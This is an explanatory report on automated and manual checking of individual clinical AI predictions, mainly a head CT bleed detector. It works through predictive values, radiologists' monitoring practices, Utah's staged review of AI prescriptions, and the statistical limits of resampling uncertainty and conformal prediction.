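# Automated real-time checking of individual AI predictions in clinical care

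## What it means to check a single AI prediction

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to read scans and score patients' risks, and some now use it to write clinical text. Usually only the clinician who receives an output examines it. A prediction-level check is a judgment about one output for one patient, not a statistic over many patients. A program that makes this judgment is called the monitor, and the deployed clinical AI it checks is called the primary model. A check is real-time if its result arrives before or while the clinician acts on the output. Retrospective review, by a person or a program, happens after the clinician has reported or acted.

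Work on checking individual AI predictions has developed largely around radiology, where most of the authorized products are. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized by the end of 2025, of which 1,094 (76.5%) were in radiology. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) put the total at about 1,600 by September 2026. As Lee and Youn point out, authorization does not mean adoption, and hospitals have taken up these tools slowly.

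Hospitals that buy commercial AI mostly get black-box models, whose users see the outputs but not the weights, the training data or the intermediate values. Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, state that most customers for commercial AI have no independent way to measure how well a product performs and must rely on the vendor. Experts could review the outputs by hand, but few departments can spare their time. This has led to interest in monitors that work without access to a model's internals.

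### One head CT, from scanner to outcome

Suppose a 74-year-old arrives at an emergency department after a fall, and the doctors order a CT scan of the head to look for bleeding inside the skull (intracranial hemorrhage). The hospital's network sends one copy of the images to the archive that radiologists read from and another to the server that runs the primary model. The model returns "bleed" or "no bleed".

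A triage tool's output normally changes the order in which radiologists read scans and leaves the reading to them. The FDA's clearance document for Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, a head CT product, describes an output that goes to the hospital's imaging management system to help prioritize the worklist. An FDA summary reposted by the firm Innolitics describes a brain CT triage tool that never lowers a scan's existing priority. If such a tool wrongly reports "no bleed," the scan keeps its place in the queue and a radiologist still reads it, though with a misleading result on the screen.

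A check can act at five points along this route, starting with the input. A program can test whether the images show a head, whether the patient moved, and whether the scan resembles those in the model's training data. Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm for the detection*, tested a bleed detector at the University Hospital of Würzburg and found that its typical false positives included motion artifacts, calcifications and tumors. A check for movement would therefore target a known cause of error. Some models return "indeterminate" instead of a prediction when a case is too unlike their training cases.

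Input checks should also catch results that never arrive, because on a worklist that marks only suspected bleeds, a missing result looks the same as a negative one. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, studied a commercial bleed detector on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals, but their data did not include how many scans the detector had failed to process.

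A monitor can check the primary model's output before the radiologist opens the scan. It might run another model on the same images and compare the two answers, or use the primary model's own confidence score. If the result is doubtful, the monitor raises a flag to signal that the output deserves less trust. Because no one has read the scan yet, the check can use only the images and the output, but its result can still change the scan's place in the queue.

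During the reading, the radiologist sees the images, the AI output and any flag together. At this point, the radiologist may accept the output without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias, or may lose time. In one study covered by a systematic review of commercial AI tools for detecting and measuring brain bleeds, the median reading took 1 minute 14 seconds longer when the AI had wrongly marked a scan as positive, and 1 minute 5 seconds longer when it had missed a bleed. A monitor can also act just before the radiologist signs the report, by comparing the draft with the AI output and prompting a second look if they conflict.

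The signed report provides an expert's written opinion, which no earlier check had. A program can extract the radiologist's conclusion from the text and compare it with the AI output, as Flanders and colleagues did. The report then stands in for ground truth, the best available determination of the right answer, but it is an imperfect substitute. Two radiologists on the team reviewed 1,726 reports by hand, most of them from cases where the detector disagreed with the language models' reading of the report, and judged 236 too ambiguous or incomplete to determine whether there was a bleed. The reporting radiologists had also seen the AI result while dictating, so it may have influenced the reports later used to grade it. A comparison at this stage counts as retrospective review, although a mismatch found within the hour could still lead to a corrected report while the patient is in the building.

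The last point at which a prediction can be checked is when the outcome is known, through a repeat scan, an operation or an expert panel's reading. This evidence is usually the strongest, but it arrives too late for the first treatment decision. Its main use is to evaluate the primary model and the monitor. It is also incomplete, because many patients with a negative scan never have another.

### Counting right and wrong outputs

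Tombach and colleagues compared their detector's outputs on 2,960 scans with the radiology reports, and another radiologist decided the cases where the two disagreed.

| | Bleed present | No bleed present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output "bleed" | 294 | 101 | 395 |
| Model output "no bleed" | 20 | 2,545 | 2,565 |
| Total | 314 | 2,646 | 2,960 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual bleeds that the model detects, here 294 of 314, or 93.6%. Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that the model correctly calls negative, here 2,545 of 2,646, or 96.2%. Calculating either one requires knowing which scans show a bleed, but a radiologist looking at a single output doesn't know that yet and needs to know how often such an output is right. The positive predictive value is the share of "bleed" outputs that are right, here 294 of 395, or 74.4%, so about one in four was wrong even though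 most people would call the model accurate. The negative predictive value is the share of "no bleed" outputs that are right, here 2,545 of 2,565, or 99.2%.

Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the condition, so a hospital cannot assume that a product's predictive values from another study will hold for its own patients. Prevalence was 10.6% in Würzburg. If it were 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 56%. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a positive predictive value between 49.6% and 60.8% for unselected emergency patients, and a negative predictive value above 94% in all its scenarios.

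A monitor needs its own table, in which the condition to detect is an error by the primary model. A false alarm is a flag on a correct output, and a missed error is a wrong output without a flag. In the Würzburg data the model was wrong on 121 scans, or 4.1%, so errors were rarer than bleeds. A hypothetical monitor that flags 80% of the wrong outputs and only 5% of the correct ones would flag about 97 errors and 142 correct outputs. Roughly three in five flags would be false alarms, and the monitor would miss about 24 errors. If the primary model improved and the monitor stayed the same, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

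All these counts depend on the accuracy of the ground truth. The additional radiologist in Würzburg reviewed only the cases where the report and the model disagreed. This review revealed 12 bleeds that the model had found and the original reports had missed. Tombach and colleagues acknowledge that a bleed both had missed would still be counted among the 2,545 correct negatives.

### Confidence is not correctness

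A monitor that acts before the report has no ground truth to compare the output with, so it can only supply a confidence signal, an estimate of how far to trust the output. Confirming that the output is right takes evidence from outside the models, such as an expert's reading or a later diagnosis.

The Würzburg detector gives each output a confidence score from 50% to 100%, which combines the case's distance from the decision threshold with a measure of the model's internal uncertainty. Tombach and colleagues tried treating every output with a score below 60% as suspicious. This sent 73 more scans to a radiologist and caught a few of the missed bleeds, but nearly all of the extra scans were negatives that the model had classified correctly. Sixteen bleeds remained undetected, all with scores of 60% or more.

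Better scores would help, but they would still describe groups of predictions rather than single ones. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is correct, so that nine in ten of the outputs it marks 90% are right. The score doesn't show which patients have the wrong outputs. Conformal prediction, which uses past labelled cases to build sets of predictions with a guaranteed average error rate, has the same limit. For a head CT, it might return "bleed", "no bleed" or both, with sets that leave out the right answer for no more than 5% of patients on average, but this does not guarantee the error rate for any individual patient.

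Agreement between two models is a confidence signal too. Models that learned from similar scans can miss the same faint bleed.

### Drift, explanation and validation

People often use "monitoring" to mean several different activities. Palama, Kadiri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, propose a framework that puts explainability and drift monitoring in separate layers and treats both as additions to pre-deployment validation. They do not test the framework, but the separation is useful because each activity provides information that the others do not.

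Drift is a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that alters a model's inputs or accuracy. Flanders and colleagues list new scanning protocols, replacement scanners and shifts in the local population among its causes. Detecting drift requires statistics over many cases. Their bleed detector marked 4.9% of scans as positive. If that share rose to 8% in the month after a hospital replaced a scanner, the rise would warrant investigation but would not show which outputs were wrong. A model with steady averages still makes errors every week, and only a check on the individual case can catch one in time. A growing number of flags from these checks may also be an early sign of drift. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* suggests using one monitor this way.

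An explanation shows the user something about how a model reached its output, which can help a person check the output but does not replace the check. The Würzburg detector colors the areas it has classified as blood, and a radiologist who sees the color on a calcification can quickly dismiss the result. For a "no bleed" output, the software produces an empty overlay, so the explanation does not help the radiologist catch a missed bleed. Explanations can also mislead, and Palama and colleagues warn that methods that rank the contributions of input features are sometimes unstable.

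Before a model is used, validation tests whether it performs well enough on a set of cases. This testing is often limited. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Even excellent validation gives the radiologist the same expectation for every scan. In Würzburg, the radiologist would expect any "bleed" output to be right about three times in four. A check on individual predictions is worth having only if it improves on that expectation by separating some of the 101 wrong "bleed" outputs from the 294 right ones.

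### Four families of tool

Automated checks on individual outputs fall into four families, which differ mainly in what they compare the output with.

One way to check a prediction is to have other models perform the same task on the same input and to treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. Stanford researchers built the Ensembled Monitoring Model from five such models. Some models instead give a measure of their own uncertainty by attaching a confidence score to each prediction, returning a set of possible answers, or withholding the prediction as indeterminate. A language model can also extract the conclusion from the clinician's report and compare it with the AI result. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues used this method in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, a study of 332,809 head CTs from 37 practices. Other tools check AI-written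 documents for statements that the patient's record or images do not support.

The need for text checkers is recent and growing. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, June 2026) describes First Read, an Aidoc product that analyzes chest X-rays and generates preliminary report text. Unlike a "bleed" output, which can be wrong in only one way, a drafted paragraph can omit a finding, invent one, or put a real one on the wrong side of the body. A single agree-or-disagree signal cannot distinguish these errors.

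The families also differ in how much they require from the vendor. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) notes that nearly all earlier techniques for estimating a model's confidence in real time need its training data, weights or intermediate outputs, which vendors of commercial products do not share. A hospital can run a second model, or compare outputs with reports, using only material it already holds, although someone has to supply labelled cases for the second model for each new task. A hospital can use the model's own confidence score only if the vendor displays it. The commercial product related to the Würzburg prototype shows either "processing completed" or "suspected bleeding", and the confidence score exists only in the research version.

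## How hospitals check clinical AI by hand: interviews and surveys

The interviews and surveys published so far suggest that hospitals usually either have a clinician compare AI results with finished reports from time to time or have no organized checking. A hospital that buys a monitor would therefore usually be replacing occasional manual checks or introducing its first organized ones.

### What sixteen radiologists described

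Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. They asked how the radiologists monitored AI, which measures mattered to them and what made monitoring difficult. The most common uses were mammography and chest X-ray analysis, each reported by eight radiologists. Five had used AI to find lung nodules on chest CT.

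Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI at the time, and many of their projects were still in early validation. Most of the answers therefore describe how a department initially evaluated a product and how it might continue to do so.

In the most common method, a radiologist reviewed a set of past examinations by hand, treated the signed report as the ground truth and noted whether the AI result matched it. Participants had done this for chest X-rays, chest CT and head CT. One had asked colleagues to add a structured code to each chest X-ray report, so that the reviewer could compare the code with the AI output without interpreting the prose. Only one participant, in the United States, used software to extract the diagnosis from reports. Larger studies have since used language models for this task.

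Some departments collected errors as they came up. Radiologists saved wrong or interesting cases to a folder in the image archive, uploaded anonymized scans for the vendor, or scanned a QR code that opened a feedback form. The colleagues who led AI work locally then reviewed these cases in time set aside for it, explained the causes of the errors to users and informed the vendor. For products that measure anatomy, such as the contours of the heart, a health professional reviewed the measurements and corrected them where necessary, which was the closest practice to a real-time check described in the interviews.

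The most common complaint was a lack of time and money. One radiologist had done the work without pay or recognition of the hours. Others had trouble persuading colleagues to log errors, even where the screen had a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI result. One pointed out that departments buy AI partly to reduce radiologists' workload, and an extra click on every case adds to it.

The button also distorts the figures because, as another radiologist put it, "you often click the errors rather than the normals". Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 40 are wrong, and radiologists record half of the wrong outputs and a tenth of the correct ones. The log would contain 20 disagreements and 96 agreements, giving an apparent error rate of 17% when the true rate is 4%. If the radiologists became busier and clicked less, the number of logged errors would fall even though the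 model had not improved.

Vendors have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale, but the help they gave hospitals varied. One US radiologist had received no advice on monitoring and had no way to send feedback. Hospitals' rules on sharing patient data sometimes kept vendors from seeing how their products performed. Patient records often lacked details such as ethnicity, which made it hard to check whether a model did worse for some groups. There was also no agreed definition of an "AI adverse event" and, unlike with drugs, no established way to report one.

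Several participants doubted that automation would solve these problems. If one program reads the reports and another reads the scans, either may have caused a mismatch, and one radiologist wanted to know how the report-reading program had been validated. Most participants thought that vendors and hospitals should share responsibility for monitoring. One did not want vendors to "mark their own homework", and several thought hospitals should take the larger share because they owe the patient a duty of care.

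Chow and colleagues approached 36 people chosen for their experience of AI or interest in it, and 16 took part. The interviewer already knew nine of the 16 and worked for a radiology AI company. This group probably monitors AI more than radiologists in general do, so "ten of 16" is not a reliable estimate for all departments and is probably too favorable. The interviews are also more than two years old. None of the participants had used models that generate text, and many more products are now on the market than the 1,016 FDA-cleared AI devices that Chow and colleagues cite for December 2024.

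### How common monitoring is

Surveys reach more people than interviews but collect less detail from each. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's. They also cite a British workforce census for 2023, in which 54% of National Health Service trusts and health boards reported using AI tools clinically. Because the two surveys covered different populations, they do not give a rate of unmonitored use, but they suggest that many departments began using AI before they had a way of checking it.

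Even when a department says that it monitors its AI, the answer is hard to interpret, because it could mean comparing several hundred cases every month or looking in a folder twice a year. Neither the surveys nor the interviews include how many wrong outputs the reviewers found, how many they missed, or whether any patient's care changed as a result. Comparing manual review with an automated monitor would require this information.

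Little of the research literature on monitoring clinical AI offers practical help. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) screened 13,329 publications for monitoring methods and found 39 that gave enough detail about measures or statistics to include. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine described a method that had been tested or put into use in a clinic, not counting trials in which the monitoring ran in the background without affecting care. The only guideline among the 39 offered little advice on which measures to use.

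Most of the 39 publications proposed familiar measures, such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and few explained the choice. Andersen and colleagues also note that if a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the staff prevent it, the prediction looks wrong afterward. A useful model can therefore seem to be losing accuracy even though it works as well as before.

Their definition of monitoring excludes a physician looking at an output and deciding whether to use it, because the physician is not trying to evaluate the model. The 39 publications therefore cover performance over many patients and omit the physician's review, which is the only check that nearly every output gets.

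More recent reviews report a similar gap. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of existing reviews, argues that researchers have made the case for monitoring often enough and should now produce evidence on how to do it, including which measurements should trigger action. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends once the software goes live. The finding doesn't fully support this, because a study can leave out an arrangement that exists, particularly if it was written soon after launch. Still, if formal oversight were routine, at least one or two of the 12 studies would probably have mentioned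 it.

### How many cases a reviewer has to read

Some of the radiologists recommended starting with a periodic manual comparison and improving it over time. How much work this involves depends on what the hospital wants to know. Suppose it wants to estimate the sensitivity of a bleed detector. If the reviewer checks n scans that do show a bleed, and the true sensitivity is p, the estimate will fall within a margin d of the truth about 95% of the time when

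n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 138 scans with a bleed. Because the reviewer does not know in advance which scans show a bleed, finding 138 of them at a prevalence of 5% requires checking about 2,770 scans. At two minutes per comparison, that takes around 92 hours for one product.

A smaller department may not have that many scans to review. The 14 hospitals whose head CTs Flanders and colleagues studied contributed about 2,100 each on average. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number of scans needed, to about 11,000. Specificity takes far fewer scans to estimate because most scans are negative. If specificity is near 96%, about 59 bleed-free scans give a margin of 5 points.

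Detecting a decline takes more cases than measuring the current level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 85% between two periods with the usual statistical test, a hospital would need about 683 bleeds in each period, or about 13,700 scans at 5% prevalence. With a yearly sample of a few hundred scans, a hospital would notice a collapse in performance but could easily miss a drop of this size, which would mean the model was missing 50% more bleeds than before.

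Hospitals can save effort by reading only some of the cases. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described one way to do this in an interview with Hall (2026), *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. A language model first compares the reports with the AI results. A radiologist then reads some of the cases where the two agree and some where they disagree, and extrapolates to the rest.

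When errors are rare, a single scan can change the extrapolated result substantially. Suppose that the reports and the detector disagree on 120 of 2,770 scans, and that a radiologist reads all 120 along with 200 of the 2,650 on which they agree. Based on the reports and the disagreements, the detector found 124 of 138 bleeds, a sensitivity of 90%. That estimate stands if the 200 agreeing scans contain no overlooked bleed. If they contain one, it represents about 13 in the full set, because the radiologist read roughly one in 13 of the agreeing scans. The estimate then falls to 124 of 151, or 82%. A hospital that uses this method should therefore report a wide range of uncertainty with the estimate.

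### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

The best-documented current protocol for manual review comes from outside the hospital. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had authorized the company Nolla Health to let an AI write initial prescriptions for acne. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire on a phone and scans their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. No clinician has to see the patient, so the protocol's required review is the main human check on each decision.

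ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review, based on the company's account. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription, and it reaches the patient only if they approve it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least once a week. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system escalated. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance to the next stage, the company must reach 95% agreement with the physicians, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval.

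Utah has set stricter thresholds for a pilot in which an AI from the company Legion renews existing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*.

| | Nolla Health (new acne prescriptions) | Legion (renewals) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician review before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 requests |
| Review of every case afterward | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
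| Review of a sample | 10% each month, plus side effects and escalations | Random sample each month |
| Agreement required to advance | 95% | Over 98%, then over 99% |

In the protocol's first stage, a physician checks each patient's prescription in real time and can stop a bad one before it does harm. In the second, a physician still sees every error, but up to a week late, when the patient may already be using the drug. In the third, only a sample is reviewed, mainly to estimate how often the AI is wrong. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 20 were wrong, a random 10% sample would contain two of the errors on average, and about 12% of the time it would contain none. The 18 or so errors outside the sample would be found only if the patient had a side effect or the system escalated the case.

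The thresholds are also less strict than they look. If the physicians agree with the AI on 95 of the first 100 patients, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In the first stage, that result would reflect the physicians' work as well as the AI's, since they can reject a dangerous prescription before anyone takes it. Nolla argues that acne is a suitable place to start because treatment is well understood and the risk is low. That is a fair reason to accept small samples here, but it would not apply to riskier drugs.

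Utah's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and makes the company fully responsible for monitoring. It lets the company give data to outside auditors vetted by the state, with individual records de-identified. If Nolla met every condition as early as possible, sampling would begin after 12 weeks and cover the remaining 40.

Critics had objected to this kind of design before Nolla's approval. In May 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in several Utah pilots would become "episodic rather than continuous". The program has since grown, and Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that three newly approved pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.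 The critics are right that sampling leaves some patients' cases without human review. But reviewing every case indefinitely would keep most of the physician work that the pilots are meant to save, so an automated check on each prescription might appeal to both critics and supporters of the pilots.

### What a human reviewer adds

A person who reviews AI outputs can notice kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, whereas a program that compares "bleed" with "no bleed" can report only that two answers differ. Someone had to look at the images to find that the detector in Würzburg tended to mistake calcifications and tumors for blood, which a hospital can warn its radiologists about. Similarly, one radiologist interviewed by Chow and colleagues described checking whether software that measures parts of the brain had highlighted the right anatomy, rather than trying to validate the measurement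 itself. A check of the number alone would miss a plausible volume taken from the wrong structure.

Human reviewers also see context that the primary model may lack. A radiologist who opens the patient's earlier scans can tell that a bleed is two weeks old and already being treated, so the output "bleed" is correct but gives no reason to move the scan up the queue. Reviewers can also check whether the product is helping at all, since a model could stay accurate without improving care. One European participant tracked how long patients waited for a chest X-ray result and whether the AI was getting the right patients to lung cancer assessment sooner.

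Human judgment is most useful as a check when it is independent of the AI's output, and the usual methods of manual review weaken that independence. If a radiologist followed a wrong AI result while reporting, a later comparison of the report with the AI result counts the shared mistake as a success. The two physicians in Utah's first stage work independently of each other, but they review a prescription that the AI has already written. Reviewers may also become less vigilant after approving a long series of mostly correct outputs.

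The remedy is to have someone read a sample of cases without seeing the AI output or the original report. This takes considerably longer than comparing finished documents. If a fresh reading of a head CT took five minutes, the 2,770 scans needed to estimate sensitivity to within 5 points would take about 230 hours instead of 92.

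## What theory says about judging a prediction without the right answer

When the right answer is unknown, a monitor can estimate how much a prediction depends on the model's training data, compare the new case with past cases whose answers are known, or check whether other models agree. Each method relies on assumptions and can give false reassurance when those assumptions are wrong.

### Sensitivity to the training data

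Pointwise reliability is how far one can trust a single prediction, as opposed to the model's average accuracy. One way to assess it is to estimate how much the prediction would change if the model had been trained on different patients. If the predicted probability of a bleed could be anywhere from 20% to 90% depending on who was in the training set, a radiologist should give it little weight.

The bootstrap is the standard way to measure how much a prediction depends on which patients were in the training set. A program draws patients at random from the original training set to make a new set of the same size, in which some patients appear several times and others not at all. It then trains a new model on this set. After many repetitions, the spread of the models' predictions for a new patient shows how sensitive the prediction is. Training hundreds of large models takes a lot of computation.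 *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) therefore proposed resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE), which approximates the retrained models without training them.

RUE uses two quantities that describe the trained model. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of its error on the training cases. The gradient of one patient's loss shows in which direction, and how strongly, that patient pulls the parameters. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, shows how sharply the total loss curves around the trained values. RUE estimates the retrained parameters as

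θ* ≈ θ − H⁻¹ L (w* − w)

where θ is the trained parameters, H is the Hessian, and L has one column of gradients for each training patient. The list w contains a 1 for every patient, and w* contains the number of times each patient appears in the resampled set. RUE repeats this for many resampled sets, makes a prediction with each θ*, and uses the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty score.

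Suppose a model predicts the same length of stay, θ, for every patient. It learned from three patients who stayed 2, 4 and 6 days, and the loss is half the squared error. Training gives θ = 4, the gradients are 2, 0 and −2, and the Hessian is 3. If a resampled set contains the first patient twice, the second once and the third not at all, the change in the patients' weights, w* − w, is (1, 0, −1). The formula gives 4 − 4/3 = 2.67 days, which is exactly the average of 2, 2 and 4. For a neural network, the formula gives only an approximation.

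Schulam and Saria also show that, for many common loss functions and a large training set, the square of the score is approximately

σ²(x) ≈ Σ rᵢ² k(x, xᵢ)

where rᵢ is the model's error on training patient i, and k(x, xᵢ) measures how similar that patient is to the new patient x in the model's own terms. The score is low when the model fits similar training patients well and the training data leave little doubt about how it should treat such patients.

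The tests of RUE used eight standard datasets, none of them clinical, and a small neural network that predicted quantities such as house prices and the strength of concrete. On most of the datasets, RUE detected large errors better than three other methods that work on an already trained model. One measure was the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every method scored below 0.56 on this measure for data from a power plant.

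A stable prediction can still be wrong, because every resampled set comes from the same original patients. If the training labels came from reports that regularly missed thin bleeds along the inside of the skull, every resampled set would repeat these mistakes, and the retrained models would all return "no bleed" for scans with such bleeds. The errors rᵢ would also be small, because the model would match the wrong labels.

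Patients missing from the training data cause a similar problem. In *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022) point out that no number of resamples can make up for a group that the original data left out. RUE might give such a patient a high score, but only if the model represents the patient as unusual. Shahbazi and Asudeh instead calculate distrust from how few similar cases the data contains and how much the answers for those cases vary. This should catch more unfamiliar patients, but it would miss consistent labelling mistakes, and someone has to decide what makes two patients similar.

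Hospitals cannot run either method on a black-box model, because RUE needs the model's gradients and both need its training data. A vendor could calculate and display the scores. For a large network, the vendor would need to approximate further, since the Hessian of a model with 10 million parameters has 100 trillion entries. Schulam and Saria suggested ways to avoid storing it but did not test them.

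### Conformal prediction in ten cases

Conformal prediction needs much less access to the model. A hospital can use it with any product that displays a probability for each answer, provided it has some past cases with known answers. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

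1. Collect n labelled cases that the model did not train on, called the calibration set.
2. Give each case a score, equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For a new case, return every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

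Suppose a hospital has ten labelled head CTs and accepts an error rate of 20%.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct answer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Score | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Here (10 + 1) × 0.8 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth score is 0.65. The method therefore returns every answer with a probability of at least 35%. If the model gives a new scan a 92% probability of a bleed, the set contains only "bleed". If it gives 60% to "bleed" and 40% to "no bleed", the set contains both, and a monitor could flag the prediction.

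The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information, so the new patient could equally well have been any of the calibration patients. The new score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh among the 11 scores. The set leaves out the correct answer only if the new score ranks tenth or eleventh, so it includes the correct answer with probability 9/11, or 81.8%. In general, if no two scores are tied,

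1 − α ≤ P(the set includes the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This probability is called the coverage. Its lower bound holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but then the sets become too large to be useful.

Ten cases are too few for a stricter target. For a 5% error rate, the method would need an eleventh score, so it has to return both answers for every scan. It needs at least 19 cases to avoid this. The coverage a hospital gets also depends on which cases it collected. With ten cases and a 20% target error rate, about one calibration set in 20 would give coverage below 60%. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a formula for this uncertainty. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 5% target, a hospital can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 8.9%.

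Exchangeability often fails when a model is used at another hospital or its patient population changes. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease models, coverage on another hospital population was only 22% to 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models returned a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, coverage was close to 90% in validation but ranged from 12% to 100% on later data.

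The kidney study recommends treating a fall in coverage as a warning that the model is outside its valid domain. But measuring coverage requires the correct answers, so the warning would come too late for the first patients. A program can instead compare new inputs with past ones and withhold predictions for unfamiliar patients. The sepsis model COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to do this.

### Why the guarantee does not apply to one patient

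Even when exchangeability holds, coverage is an average over patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients take blood thinners, and the sets include the correct answer for 10 of those 100 and 890 of the other 900. Coverage is 90%, but a doctor who relied on the sets for a patient on blood thinners would usually be misled.

Average coverage can also be high when performance is poor on the condition that matters. If 5% of patients have a bleed, a program that returns "no bleed" for every scan achieves 95% coverage and misses every bleed. Vovk shows how to prevent this by calibrating separately for each correct answer (here, "bleed" and "no bleed"). At a 5% error rate, the prediction sets would then include "bleed" for at least 95% of patients who have one. This controls something like sensitivity, but not the predictive values.

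In a two-answer task, a set that contains both answers cannot be wrong, so the predictive values depend heavily on how many sets contain both. Suppose coverage is 95% for 1,000 patients and 600 of the sets contain both answers. All 50 errors are then among the 400 patients with a single answer, so 12.5% of single answers are wrong. A screen that displayed "bleed" beside "95% guaranteed" would mislead the radiologist.

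Gaps between groups also appear in clinical data. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of biomarkers and cognitive scores in two Alzheimer's disease cohorts. Overall coverage met the intended level, but coverage for the highest-risk group fell short in 57 of the 68 combinations of group, model and target they examined. In one cohort, the forecast ranges covered 83% of visits by patients with more severe dementia, compared with the intended 90%. The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points for groups at high genetic or clinical risk and zero for demographic groups.

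Calibrating each group separately helps only if the group has enough cases. The method Zhong and colleagues used for very small groups gives a coverage of n/(n + 1) for a group of n calibration patients, or 80% for four. For people with two copies of the high-risk APOE4 gene variant, separate calibration reduced coverage from 87% to 56%. A combined method raised it to 91%, but with forecast ranges about 1.5 times as wide. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that calibrating around each individual sometimes improved coverage for subgroups, but often produced much larger prediction sets and results that varied more between runs.

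A hospital would ideally want conditional coverage, meaning that the prediction set includes the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α for this patient's exact inputs. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible relationship between inputs and answers. At a 5% error rate, a method with this guarantee would have to include "bleed" and "no bleed" each at least 95% of the time for almost any scan. It would therefore return both answers at least 90% of the time, even for easy scans.

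No two head CTs are identical, so no patient in the calibration set has exactly the same scan as a new patient. The other cases provide no evidence about the new one unless we assume that similar scans tend to have similar answers. The proof does not apply when inputs repeat. For example, a risk score based on three yes-or-no questions has only eight possible inputs, and a hospital could collect enough patients for each.

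The result is even worse for predictions of a quantity, such as blood pressure. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* that a method that guarantees conditional coverage would have to return infinitely wide ranges for any input that does not repeat. They suggest dividing patients into groups in advance and guaranteeing coverage within each group.

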